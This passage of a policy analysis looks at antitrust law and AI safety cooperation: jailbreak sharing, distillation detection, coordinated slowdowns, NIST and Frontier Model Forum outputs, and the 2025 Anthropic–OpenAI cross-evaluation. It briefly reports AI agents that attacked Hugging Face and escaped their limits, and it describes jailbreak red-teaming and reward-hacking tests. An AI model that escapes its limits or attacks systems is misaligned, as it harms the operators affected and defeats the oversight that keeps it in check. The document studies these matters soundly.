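Consortia use the word "precompetitive", but it doesn't appear in the Sherman Act. A court would ask what competition an agreement removes and whom that harms. The kidney markers are an easy case. Merck and Novartis gave up the chance to keep a better test to themselves, but they still competed on drugs, and regulators let any company use the markers.

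A maker of another kidney test could still have complained that the PSTC had unfairly left its product out. A small drug company could have complained that a patent holder refused to license a marker that the consortium had made standard. Both complaints would have been weak in 2008, because use of the markers was voluntary and the old blood tests were still required.

The antitrust question would have been much harder if the members had agreed to abandon every drug that raised KIM-1 in rats. The science would have been the same, but the members would have been deciding together which products to sell.

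### A shared list of model vulnerabilities

The best precedent for sharing jailbreaks and other weaknesses comes from computer security. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department issued a joint statement on companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as an attack's signature and the defence against it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished such information from prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans.

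Most of what the Forum's members exchange under their 2025 agreement fits this description. A rival can learn from a list of jailbreaks how to break a model, but little about what the model costs or when its successor will come out. The agreement's third category, capabilities of concern, is riskier to share. If a developer tells its rivals that an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, it warns them of a danger but also reveals how far along it is. Mondaq places discussions of model capabilities, release dates and spending on training closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

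Some competition might still be lost. A developer that spends heavily on finding weaknesses gives up part of its lead when it shares them, and its rivals may decide to spend less and wait for its warnings. The Forum's limits on use also amount to an agreement that members won't advertise against one another with what they learn, and a customer who bought the weaker model could object. The members have a good defense under the rule of reason, because the restriction makes the sharing possible. Developers outside the Forum have a stronger complaint, because they get no warnings.

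### Sharing about rivals that copy models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to act against companies that copy their models. Hindustan Times carried the report as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which explains the technique, called distillation. A developer sends large numbers of questions to an existing "teacher" model and trains a new "student" model on the answers, which gives the student many of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. The three companies were trying to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service and identify who was behind them.

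Their safety argument was that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with a deadly pathogen. Many Chinese developers also release their models for anyone to download, so nobody could restore the safeguards afterwards.

The three companies also had a commercial motive. US officials estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings. The copies are cheaper and take away customers. None of the three expects to win customers from the other two by hiding how it detects copying, so they can share their methods under the "precompetitive" test. But they share them to stop a fourth company from competing with all three, and the test doesn't cover the effect on that company.

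Stopping people from breaking a contract is normally lawful, and each of the three can block a suspicious account on its own. Sharing the technical signs of copying also resembles the cyber warnings of the 2014 statement. An agreement that all three will cut off anyone whom one of them accuses would be more dangerous. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic has publicly accused, could object, as could customers who want cheaper models. A small start-up that sends many questions for an innocent reason might have the most sympathetic case, since one company's mistake could cut it off from three of the best models in a single day.

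People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. That month, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the sharing. He declined to judge it and said only that "it's certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

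### An agreement to slow development

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow the development of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight go through the essay's three steps. The antitrust difficulty lies mainly in the second, in which developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits. The first step, independent evaluators working inside each company, needs no agreement between rivals, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. The third is cooperation with other governments, including undemocratic ones.

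Developers might agree to limit their work through checkpoints, where a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass particular safety tests before anyone developed it further. They might also cap the computing power used in training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on computing power looks most like a classic limit on output. A short delay to finish joint testing would be easier to defend, because it serves a project that might benefit customers.

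This agreement puts more competition at risk than the other cases do. Customers might have to wait longer for better models and pay more for existing ones. Customers, states, federal agencies and any developer that the others pressed to join could all object. Holland & Knight thinks that if a court saw the agreement as only a limit on output, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. The research act wouldn't help either, since it doesn't protect promises to restrict the partners' own research.

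Supporters of a slowdown can reply that antitrust law was made for ordinary products. Bad work by an engineering firm harms its client, but an uncontrolled AI system could harm millions of people who never bought anything. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it gives little reason to expect a judge to ignore the law as it stands.

An AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, but it risks a lawsuit if it agrees with them to slow down together. Drug companies never had this problem because the FDA decides when each company may begin testing a drug in people. A cautious company doesn't have to worry that a careless one will start without permission, so C-Path could leave the question of pace out of its consortia.

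### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the guidelines set out "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC under President Trump, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

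The two agencies have been slow to issue a replacement. They opened a public inquiry in February 2026. In March, Assefi said the government wanted to give businesses clearer guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The comment period closed in May, and by July the agencies had issued nothing, according to aicentral.

The old guidelines would probably have done little for the Forum anyway. Their general safety zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. The zone for research required at least three independent efforts outside the collaboration. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the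 Forum, so there are probably not three comparable American efforts outside it. Chinese developers might bring the number to three if the agencies counted them.

Companies have other ways to reduce their uncertainty, and they differ in how much they protect.

| | Who acts | What the companies gain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement or guidelines | FTC and Justice Department | They know what the agencies normally won't challenge | States and private parties can sue |
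| Business review letter | Justice Department, at a company's request | They learn whether it intends to challenge a particular plan | The same, and the letter covers only that plan |
| Notice under the research act | The companies themselves | The rule of reason and single damages | Anyone can still sue |
| Exemption | Congress | The conduct it covers is lawful | They may stray outside its terms |

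The agencies can't create an antitrust exemption themselves. Their guidance doesn't bind courts in private cases, but courts may find it persuasive, according to Mondaq.

### Anthropic's request for a waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared these talks to how airlines cooperate on safety.

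The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about discussions already under way, which Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, says appeared to concern safety in general and not a slowdown. Amodei also wanted to allow coordination on the pace of development. Both can be right, since comparing tests needs no waiver and a joint cap on computing power probably does. The word "narrow" is harder to accept, because Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

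Officials of both parties responded coolly to the companies' requests. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, noted that the companies were asking for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division under Biden, said genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't forbid it.

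Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who had taken charge of the antitrust division by September, was more open. He said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, and that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, none of them had asked for a meeting.

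If doubt about the law was holding back the developers' safety work, as people familiar with the copying project had said in April, they could have described a plan to the Justice Department and asked for a business review letter. Perhaps they feared drawing attention to what they were already doing, or preferred to wait for something better from Congress. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks developers have more room than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes. Antitrust law seems unlikely to prohibit the kind of joint testing that C-Path's example supports, though it would add costs, including legal fees.

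By autumn 2026, businesses had not settled whether an agreement between rivals to slow down for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a debate on the question, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), on 17 November.

### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, it would cover the shared list of vulnerabilities and at least some of the sharing about copied models. It would not cover an agreement to slow development, because it applies only to sharing information. Congress created a similar exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies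 that exchange technical information about cyberattacks.

The proposal's fate was still undecided at the start of December 2026. In mid-September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal was part of Congress's annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" the exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The past tense and the word "sought" in the headline suggest that it had since run into trouble.

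The House and Senate were still negotiating a common version of the bill in November (Defense Daily, *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late push to add chip export limits to the bill. Developers therefore can't rely on the exemption yet. If the final bill leaves it out, Banks and Schiff will have to start again in the new Congress in January, when Schiff's party will control both chambers.

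### Whether safety cooperation shuts out smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's proposal because a few companies with common commercial interests would write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Ferguson called the combination of regulation and exemption "moat digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep challengers out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse".

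A shared safety standard can shut out a competitor even if nobody intends it to. If the largest developers agreed that every model must pass certain tests before release, and running those tests took fifty specialists, Google could spare the staff but a company with eighty employees couldn't, even if its model were safe. According to aicentral, a company that helps set such a threshold also gains influence over when a rival's model clears it. aicentral cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of exclusive access, because only its members can use a powerful model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure.

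Part of this charge is overstated. aicentral also claims that the developers share the results of the government's evaluations among themselves, but NIST's public descriptions of CAISI's agreements don't mention any such access. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises and might benefit from a looser standard. A small developer's model can also be dangerous, and the purpose of a sound test is to keep any model that fails it off the market, whatever the developer's size.

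Smaller developers can also gain a lot from cooperation. A company that can't afford to develop its own test for biological risk can use one that its larger rivals have developed and published, just as any drug company may use KIM-1 without joining the PSTC. Whether smaller developers benefit depends on whether outsiders get the method and whether someone other than the large companies decides who has passed.

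The NIST consortium is hard to challenge on both points because its admission is open and its inventions are in the public domain. The Forum is easier to challenge because the companies on its board would gain from excluding a rival. As long as its recommendations are voluntary, a smaller developer can ignore them and still sell its models. If a law or the large companies' customers began to require them, the Forum would be in much the same position as the society that wrote the boiler code.

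## What the bodies produced and who accepts it

C-Path's kidney project ended with an FDA letter that let drug companies use seven named markers in rat studies. The two AI bodies have so far produced mainly documents. A developer that follows one may still have to convince a regulator, a customer or a court that its advice is sound, so a document's value depends largely on who has accepted it and for what.

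### Four kinds of standing

Anyone can publish advice on how to test an AI model. The influence of such advice depends on its author's reputation, and a company can normally ignore the advice without consequences.

The author can also submit a draft to a standards organisation, a private body in which experts from companies, governments and universities negotiate a text. The draft is only a proposal until they broadly agree on a text, which then becomes a voluntary consensus standard.

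A practice gains more force when a law or contract refers to it. A state can offer a legal defence to companies that follow a guideline, or a bank can refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't follow it. With qualification, which the FDA gave the kidney markers, the regulator also judges the evidence itself.

| Standing | Who grants it | What a company gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Nobody but the author | Ideas it can use or ignore | The Forum's issue briefs |
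| Draft submitted to a standards organisation | Nobody, until the experts agree | An early view of a possible standard | Planned for NIST's "zero drafts" |
| Practice named in a law or contract | Legislators or a customer | A legal defence or a sale | NIST's Generative AI Profile, in Texas |
| Qualified method | A regulator | It needn't prove the method again | KIM-1 in rats |

A result doesn't have to go through these stages in order. Texas named a NIST guideline in a law without waiting for a standards organisation to adopt it. A result with more legal force isn't necessarily better. Legislators can name a guideline without checking whether it makes anything safer, and a standards committee may settle on a procedure because nobody objects to it. By contrast, a regulator has to look at whether a method works before qualifying it.

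### The five working groups of 2024

By June 2024 the NIST consortium had five working groups. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, said their job was to implement parts of President Biden's executive order. In *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, Taylor, another NIST adviser, listed shared guidance and draft standards among the consortium's activities. Taylor also presented NIST's consortia as partnerships for "pre-competitive" challenges, and C-Path sees its own consortia the same way.

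The members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after the government announced the consortium. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three results members presented there. The table matches these results to the working groups by subject, which is partly a guess.

| Working group | Result presented in December 2024 | NIST's own work on the subject |
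|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Findings on a voluntary reporting template | Generative AI Profile, in draft by April 2024 |
| Synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI) | None named | Report in draft by April 2024 |
| Evaluations | Findings on tests for chemical and biological misuse | Guidance due under the executive order |
| Red-teaming | None named | Guidelines due under the executive order |
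| Safety and security | Assessments of safeguards against misuse | Guidelines on misuse risk, in draft during 2024 |

NIST gave only a selection, so the two groups without a named result may have done something too.

The reporting template belongs to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guideline that lists twelve risks of generative AI and suggests what organisations can do about them. The risks range from confident false statements to help with chemical weapons. An organisation could use the template to report its risk management in a standard form, and a customer could compare two developers' answers. But a developer that fills it in only describes its own work. If it writes that it tested its model for help with pathogens, the reader still doesn't know whether the test would have detected such help.

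The chemical and biological work came closer to the PSTC's subject, since it dealt with how to test for a specific danger. NIST announced findings in three areas: capability assessment (what a model can do), threat modelling (who might misuse it and for which step of an attack), and test design. Distinguishing these areas matters because a model can do well on exam questions about virology and still be little help to someone who can't grow a virus. The announcement didn't include the findings themselves, so a laboratory couldn't use it to improve a test.

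The work on safeguards concerned models that developers offer as a service, which customers use over the internet without receiving the model itself. Members surveyed the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse and the next steps, but did not present this as a tested solution.

### What NIST would have published anyway

The executive order required NIST to deliver several documents between the summer of 2024 and January 2025, whether or not a consortium existed. They included the guideline for generative AI, a guide to secure software, red-teaming guidelines and a report on synthetic content. According to Tabassi's timeline, four drafts were open for public comment in April 2024, only two months after NIST announced the consortium's members, so the members are very unlikely to have written them.

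The Generative AI Profile has an even older origin in the Generative AI Public Working Group, which NIST set up in June 2023, eight months before it announced the consortium's members. In the acknowledgements, NIST thanks the group, its own staff and guest researchers. The profile mentions the consortium as a body that will continue the work. Consortium members may have sent in comments, but the document would almost certainly exist without them.

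NIST's guidelines on the misuse of powerful models (NIST AI 800-1) are a harder case. The Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford nonprofit, belonged to the consortium, and one of its researchers, Schuett, sat on a task force of the fifth working group. The centre still sent NIST written comments on the draft, as any outsider could. Schuett may also have raised the same points in the task force, but he evidently didn't regard membership as a substitute for public comment.

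NIST opened the second draft of these guidelines for comment on 15 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft includes an appendix of about sixteen pages on chemical and biological misuse. Consortium members had presented their findings on the subject a month earlier, and those findings may well have influenced the appendix. If so, this is probably the consortium's most useful contribution to a published text. The draft seems to have stalled, though. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the next three documents in the series, 800-2 to 800-4, but left out this one, 800-1.

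The later documents cover automated evaluations, statistical models for evaluations, and monitoring after release. NIST presented them as CAISI's work. It also counted the consortium's contract with more than 290 organisations among CAISI's partnerships. The benefits of these partnerships include access to private tests. Consortium members could therefore have helped with the documents without credit.

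FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is difficult to say exactly which work members did themselves. On the available evidence, the template and the findings on chemical and biological tests are the most likely to be members' own work. NIST would probably have published nearly the same guidelines without the consortium, whereas the package of kidney data would not have existed without Merck and Novartis.

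### Whether the work resumed in August 2026

At the December 2024 meeting, NIST expected to admit new members in 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that the working groups were helping to carry out. NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans in its March 2026 presentation, and it did not issue its call for members until May 2026. If activity resumed in August 2026, as NIST expected, the members had gone about twenty months since their first meeting with little or no visible output.

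No public statement from NIST appears to confirm that it resumed. NIST updated its application page on 20 October 2026 to describe how to join, but mentioned no meeting or finished work by any task group. Only members see the list of activities, so the omission is weak evidence that nothing happened, and the groups may have been meeting since August.

NIST's other AI work continued. In May 2026 it brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to handle AI incidents, and in November it published their findings. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes detailed recommendations on monitoring AI agents and preserving evidence, but doesn't mention the consortium. NIST can evidently gather such a group without asking anyone to sign a research contract. The consortium needs to offer something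 a workshop can't, such as long-running tests on members' models.

### The six task groups and their "zero drafts"

In its May 2026 announcement, NIST assigned the new task groups the following work:

- Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV): a draft standard for checking whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its intended use.
- Annotation: tools for NIST's ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and effects of AI systems.
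- Evaluation methods: a list of the most important gaps in the science of AI evaluation.
- BENGAL: ways to reduce false information, data leaks, faulty reasoning and weakness to attack in language models, together with the intelligence research agency IARPA.
- Documentation cards: templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- Chemical and biological security: an exchange of new approaches to measurement, continued from the first period.

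The first group is writing what NIST calls a zero draft, a full proposal for a standard written before any standards organisation has started work on one. NIST wants to speed up the usual process and hear from people who don't normally take part in it. It first asks the public which topics to choose and publishes an outline. After receiving comments, it writes a complete draft, revises it, and submits it to a standards organisation, whose experts may then change it.

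The consortium has only a small formal part in NIST's zero drafts. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists it as one of four sources of input, along with emails, listening sessions held by outside groups, and a working group that coordinates standards. A member with a good idea for a draft could also just email it. NIST calls the drafts its own proposals, however much others contribute.

The first complete draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, appeared in July 2026, sixteen months after NIST put the project online. Its named authors, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), are both at NIST. For now the draft is published advice, listing what a developer should or could include in a public description of a model or dataset. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST took comments until 16 September and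 plans to submit the final version to a standards organisation after further rounds of input.

The TEVV draft matters more for the comparison with C-Path because it deals with testing. In July 2026 it was still an outline. NIST intends it as a general framework to help organisations set requirements and plan tests, and has ruled out a focus on specific methods, whereas the PSTC tested specific markers such as KIM-1. Even if the draft becomes a standard, a developer that follows it will be able to say that it planned its testing properly, but not that it has a valid way to test whether a model helps users with pathogens.

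NIST has a good reason to start with a framework. Rat kidneys worked the same way in 2018 as in 2008, but a test that is hard for this year's AI models may be easy for next year's. A slow standards process could therefore approve tests that nobody needs any more. But a framework's advice can be so general that a company with poor tests can follow it too.

BENGAL may have the shortest route to practical use. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so it already has a likely customer. If an intelligence agency required its suppliers to pass a test developed under BENGAL, the test would bind them without any new law.

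### What the Forum publishes

The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and comments on government proposals. It groups its work under biology, cyber risks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and frontier frameworks, which are companies' written rules for handling dangerous abilities in their models. Its biosafety papers cover how to classify tests, how much detail to report, and which abilities should trigger stronger protection. Biological risk is a sensible place to start, since developers seem to agree more about what counts as dangerous in biology than in most other fields.

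All of this is published advice, but the Forum can still achieve a good deal with it because the companies on its board make many of the most capable models and can adopt a recommendation without outside approval. For instance, if all six companies used the jailbreak rating scale that the Forum proposed in November 2026, a "severe" jailbreak would mean the same thing at OpenAI and at Google. C-Path can't change drug testing as directly because it needs the FDA's agreement.

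The Frontier Model Forum's advice on reporting incidents to the government shows its members' interests most clearly. It recommends precise definitions of what companies must report, written with input from those companies. It also argues for deadlines that leave time for a thorough analysis, because early reports may be unreliable. Much of this makes sense, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

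On deadlines, though, the events of 2026 count against the Forum. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, AI companies disclosed other cases in which agents had escaped their limits. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Incomplete reports on the first day, improved later, would have served the public better than reliable ones after a long wait.

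The same task force, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents in November 2026. If it adopts the Forum's definitions, they will become part of a government scheme.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also funds outside research. Its founders and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, over three times the Forum's operating revenue in fiscal year 2025. The Forum reported on grants addressing biological risks in June 2025 and announced a new group of grantees that December.

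The fund is probably the Forum's best answer to the complaint that developers only judge themselves. An outside laboratory can look for weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed or would rather not find. But a grantee that wants to test the newest models may depend on the same few companies for both money and access. A laboratory that hopes for a second grant also has a reason to soften its criticism. The philanthropic money only partly solves this problem.

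A grant also doesn't give the resulting test any official standing. If a grantee develops an excellent test of whether a model can help someone make a toxin, the six members may start using it, but no authority has to consider the evidence for it, and developers outside the group can keep using a worse one.

### Laws and company policies that refer to this work

NIST's Generative AI Profile has gained more official acceptance than anything else connected with the consortium. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans AI systems intended for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company sued by the state's attorney general has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the profile or another recognised framework. A company might use the consortium's reporting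 template to show compliance, which would give the members' own work some indirect legal value.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect the same month. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's papers are obvious candidates for the latter because six large developers back them. But the law requires developers to describe their approach, and it doesn't guarantee that following the Forum's advice is enough.

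Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Five of the Forum's members signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Forum's papers could influence what the Commission regards as good testing, but the legal benefit comes from following the code. Once a European harmonised standard exists, developers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply.

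The Forum's influence on developers' safety policies is harder to assess. All six Forum members have published such a policy, and the Forum writes about what these policies should look like. When a member's policy matches a Forum paper, the company may have followed the paper, or the paper may describe what the company was already doing. The Forum's influence would be clearer if a member tightened its policy after a paper appeared and cited the paper as the reason.

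### What a developer would gain by supplying data

A drug company that supplies its data once can then cite the 2008 decision qualifying KIM-1 whenever it uses the marker in rat studies. Without that decision, a company planning such studies for twenty new drugs might have to argue with the FDA about the marker's value twenty times.

This reward was limited, because companies still had to run the older tests and avoided only arguments with regulators. Rivals that contributed nothing got the same benefit. Merck and Novartis took part anyway, perhaps because they already had much of the data and wanted regulators to accept their own markers rather than someone else's.

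Even this modest reward depends on an obligation, because a regulator can only spare companies work they would otherwise have to do. American AI developers, unlike drug companies, need no federal permission to test or release their products. The White House task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The voluntary accord of September provides for outside auditors. If these auditors accepted certain tests, developers could save time by using those tests, but a developer that dislikes an auditor's demands can leave the accord.

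Of the rules in force in late 2026, the EU's come closest to the drug model, because developers there have a duty and the code gives them a recognised way to fulfil it. But the benefit comes from following the code as a whole, so a developer that proves its test for biological risk is sound doesn't receive a ruling that it may rely on the test for all its later models. The Texas defence is even narrower, since it covers violations of one state's law and has little to do with the large-scale dangers the Forum concentrates on.

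Governments can also encourage sharing by removing the legal risk. The task force considered ways to let operators of banks, power grids and other essential services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offers companies similar protection, was due to expire in December 2026. Such protection makes it safer for a company to admit a weakness but gives it no reason to prove that its tests are good.

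### Customers, insurers and courts

Some people think voluntary standards can work without a regulator. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that the AI industry can regulate itself effectively, provided it works with the government and other interested groups. The idea also has supporters in the administration. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards.

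Several groups could then enforce a standard. A hospital could refuse to buy a model whose developer ignores it, and an insurer could charge that developer more. If the model caused harm, a court could treat the standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. One precedent is the electrical testing laboratory that American fire insurers paid for in the 1890s, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers had good commercial reasons to want its approval.

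The approach works best when those who can enforce a standard are also harmed by a failure. A hospital suffers if its model gives wrong doses, so it will probably ask whether the model was tested for that. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Insurers have a similar difficulty. They learned about electrical fires from thousands of claims, but they have no such history for an AI disaster, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay.

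Courts don't depend on customers' interests, but they usually act after the harm is done. They can also reject an industry's view of how much care is enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather warnings. Few tug owners provided such radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. By the same logic, following the Forum's advice might not protect an AI developer from liability if all six members had neglected an obvious test.

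Voluntary standards therefore seem adequate for many everyday faults, such as false answers, leaked data and biased decisions about job applicants, where customers notice the harm and can go elsewhere. They protect less well against rare disasters that mostly affect third parties. This is a particular problem for the Forum, which chose to work on those disasters.

### How much official acceptance each AI body has

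The NIST consortium lacks the official acceptance that C-Path won for its kidney markers. NIST is not a regulator and can't qualify a test, and the draft standard on testing contains no specific methods. The consortium could plausibly gain wider influence, because standards organisations, legislators and government customers already take NIST's documents seriously. To benefit from this, members would have to produce something that NIST couldn't have written without them. The restarted group on chemical and biological security has the best chance of doing so.

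The Forum's recommendations have no official acceptance either, and no authority has to consider them. Its members can adopt them directly, so they can take effect quickly, which makes the Forum useful despite its lack of official standing. But a developer gains no legal certainty by showing the Forum that a test works, so it has little reason to share evidence that a test doesn't work.

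## What the AI bodies could still add

Neither AI body needs a new law to start copying C-Path. A few developers could check one safety test together under contracts they have already signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic came close to doing so in 2025. The later steps are harder because a shared store of results needs an organization that competing developers trust to run it, and official acceptance of a test needs a public body willing to judge it.

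### A small group for one test

The easiest addition is a small group that checks a single test by a set date. In the NIST consortium, a few developers and outside testers could form such a group within one of the new task groups and write down in advance what result would mean the test had failed. The consortium's contract already covers work on a method that NIST will publish. NIST would have to choose participants for the models and data they can bring, rather than in the order they apply, and process staff changes within days.

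Biology already has a task group, but it would be an awkward first subject because the 2023 contract keeps sensitive results on particular models out of the consortium. Reward hacking would be easier, since developers can discuss it without helping anyone build a weapon. The project would show whether members can work this way, although a good test for reward hacking would prove nothing about weapons.

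The Forum is probably the better place to develop a test of dangerous abilities, because its members may already discuss these under their 2025 agreement. Its AI Safety Fund could pay an outside laboratory to write the test. The board would have to let someone outside the six companies lead the group, and promise in advance to publish the result even if it embarrassed a member. The board could make both changes on its own, but the companies on it have little reason to do so unless customers or governments start asking for proof.

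### Developers checking one another's tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Both companies covered the same six models, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They tested the models through the public programming interface (API), and each relaxed some of the outer safety filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

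Anthropic relied mainly on an AI agent that played a user and led each model through long, unusual conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 then graded the transcripts, nearly all without labels showing which model had produced them. The pathologists at Merck and Novartis lacked this protection against bias. However, Claude Opus 4 was also one of the six models tested, so it graded some of its own conversations.

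The exercise exposed mistakes by the automatic grader in at least one test, one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios. Once OpenAI accounted for them, the Claude models did about as well as OpenAI's o3. A company that grades only its own models may overlook such mistakes for a long time, because the grader was built for those models' style of answering.

But the pilot couldn't show whose tests were better. The Claude models did worse overall than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o4-mini was among the models that did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse, although Anthropic still rated it well overall. One of the tests may have been poor, or they may have measured different things, since resisting a trick differs from refusing a plain request. To find out, the companies would have needed a separate measure of how dangerous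 the six models were, just as the microscope provided a separate measure of kidney damage.

Both companies also warned against precise comparisons. Each knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI had found some of its attacks by having people probe particular models, and then replayed them on others. Attacks collected this way can miss a weakness that only the other company's model has.

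The two companies later discussed a binding agreement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the terms: each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the data. The draft left out unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the same report.

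The outcome of the deal is unclear. Rai described the talks as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article on an investment site, that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan cited a podcast's summary of the reporting.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester who sends a rival's model many questions also collects the answers needed to copy it by distillation. A company that releases a model after a rival's written warning leaves a record that could be used against it in court. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, also made the second point. Both obstacles are plausible, though Ehsan has no evidence that either ended the talks. He concludes that such testing can hardly stay voluntary, because a company that stays out avoids the record. This may be too pessimistic, since the 2025 pilot was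 voluntary and both companies published unflattering results about themselves.

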